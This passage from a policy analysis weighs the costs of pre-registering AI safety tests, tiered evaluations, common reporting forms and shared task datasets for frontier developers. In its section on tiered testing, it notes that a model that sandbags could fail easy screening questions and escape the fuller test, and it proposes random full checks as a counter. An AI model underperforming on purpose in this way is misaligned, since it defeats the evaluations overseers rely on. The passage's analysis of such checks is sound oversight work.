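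Even unanimous support among experts would not show that registration is worth the administrative work. Experts can agree, for example, that every test should have a large human baseline without having the budget for one.

### Benefits that saved tests don't measure

Registration on its own saves almost no tests, so s is close to zero and the formula gives a net loss of nc, or $0.5 million a year for the five developers. The formula leaves out the value of registration in exposing selective reporting.

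Under the guidelines by Kelly and colleagues, a randomised study that documents its design but omits pre-registration and disclosure fails one of the validity criteria, even if its evidence about cause and effect is otherwise sound. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly warns that a rigorous test can be uninformative if its results are reported selectively. Hiding half the results of a good $1 million test wastes more money than registering the test would cost.

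The expected benefit of registration is roughly the chance that it prevents a disaster multiplied by the damage the disaster would have caused. The state laws define $1 billion of damage from one incident as catastrophic. If registration costs a total of $0.5 million a year, it breaks even by preventing one such disaster every 2,000 years, or fewer if the damage would be greater.

This seems to make the case easily, but nearly any safety measure passes such a test when the possible damage is large enough. It helps to break the probability into steps. Assume, for illustration, that:

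- in one year out of ten, a developer would report a dangerous test selectively;
- half of the time, someone compares the report with the plan and notices;
- half of those discoveries lead the developer to add the missing safeguards;
- without the safeguards, one case in 100 would end in a $1 billion disaster.

The yearly chance of preventing a disaster is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.025%. Its expected value is $250,000, half of what registration costs. If the chance of a disaster in the last step were 2% instead of 1%, the benefit would equal the cost, and at 10% it would be five times the cost. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so this estimate can't settle whether registration is worthwhile. But the case for registration depends heavily on someone reading the plans. If nobody does, the probability in the second step is zero and so is this benefit, although a developer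 that wrongly expects a reader may still behave better.

The $0.5 million could instead pay for at least one more government evaluation a year, based on the rough ceiling for CAISI's costs. Registration is the better use of the money if developers often hide results, and the extra evaluation is better if their tests are honest but too weak. A regulator could find out which problem is more common by demanding the results of every run of a few tests and comparing them with what the developers published.

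The formula can also overstate the benefit of sharing, because it counts every avoided test as a saving, even a replication that would have caught an error.

### Cheaper designs

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap and unintrusive tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and requiring more only when the results are inconclusive or worrying. In their cyber example, a regulator would normally ask for HonestCyberEval and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. The AI Security Institute's tiers follow the same logic. After a meeting in Seoul, the Institute (2026) reported that the government network also advises evaluators to test in more depth only when a lightweight test gives them reason to.

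Suppose a light test costs $20,000 and a full one $500,000. Giving ten models the full test costs $5 million. If all ten take the light test and only two need the full one, the total is $1.2 million. But a new frontier model will often do so well on the light test that it needs the full one anyway. If all ten do, the total is $5.2 million, which is $200,000 more than full tests alone. As with the European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models, most of the saving is on weaker models.

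The method also depends on the light test catching dangerous models. A model that sandbags or is poorly prompted could fail the easy questions and never be given the hard ones. The AI Security Institute considers it an open question how far lower-tier results can substitute for higher-tier ones. A regulator could give the full test to a random 10% of the models that the light test clears, and publish how often the two results differ.

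Developers can also tier the paperwork. A developer that runs the same benchmark on every version of a model could register one standing plan a year and add a line for each run. It would write a full plan only for a new test or one that could change a release decision. Auditors could also vary how closely they look. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification.

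A developer could send one summary of internal risks to California, New York and Illinois each quarter, with a short annex for anything that only one state requires. Under the earlier assumptions, this would cut the work from 240 hours a year to about 160, or from 480 if the developer now writes each summary from scratch. The summary would have to meet the strictest deadline and the broadest definition among the three states.

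A common filing needs a standard form, which the institutes haven't agreed on. According to the AI Security Institute's notes, the network's discussions in San Diego left open how flexible a reporting template should be. A rigid form makes reports easy to compare but may have no place for an unexpected finding, while a flexible one lets each developer decide what to emphasise. Fixed fields for the model version, settings, scores and number of runs, followed by free text, would avoid most of both problems. This form would also save readers time. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a lengthy investigation that traced inconsistent scores to different harnesses, which a single field could have revealed.

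The regulators could all come to rely on whichever of them checks least, so each should keep the right to ask follow-up questions, even though the saving will then be smaller than the reduction in forms.

Developers can share tasks and human baselines while keeping their own models' scores private. This shares most of the reusable work and avoids many of the trade-secret and antitrust problems, because no developer learns how a rival's unreleased model performed. It should also reduce the time lawyers spend on each exchange.

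Sharing only tasks and baselines may be the best of the cheaper designs, as an example with invented but plausible figures shows. If five developers each need a $1 million test and share everything, including results, they might pool 60% of the work at a cost of $100,000 each, for a net saving of $1.9 million. If they share only tasks and baselines, they might pool 50% at a cost of $30,000 each, for a net saving of $1.85 million. Sharing results adds little to the saving because a score for one model rarely replaces a test of another.

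The Frontier Model Forum's members have already developed some biology and cybersecurity datasets together, and the institutes' joint guidance covers how to choose a suitable existing evaluation, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. A government could pay for such a dataset and lend it to every developer under secure conditions. Five developers would not need to negotiate with each other, so the administrative work would be little more than a licence form and a log of who had used the tasks. Someone would also have to pay to correct faulty tasks and replace those that leak or become too easy.
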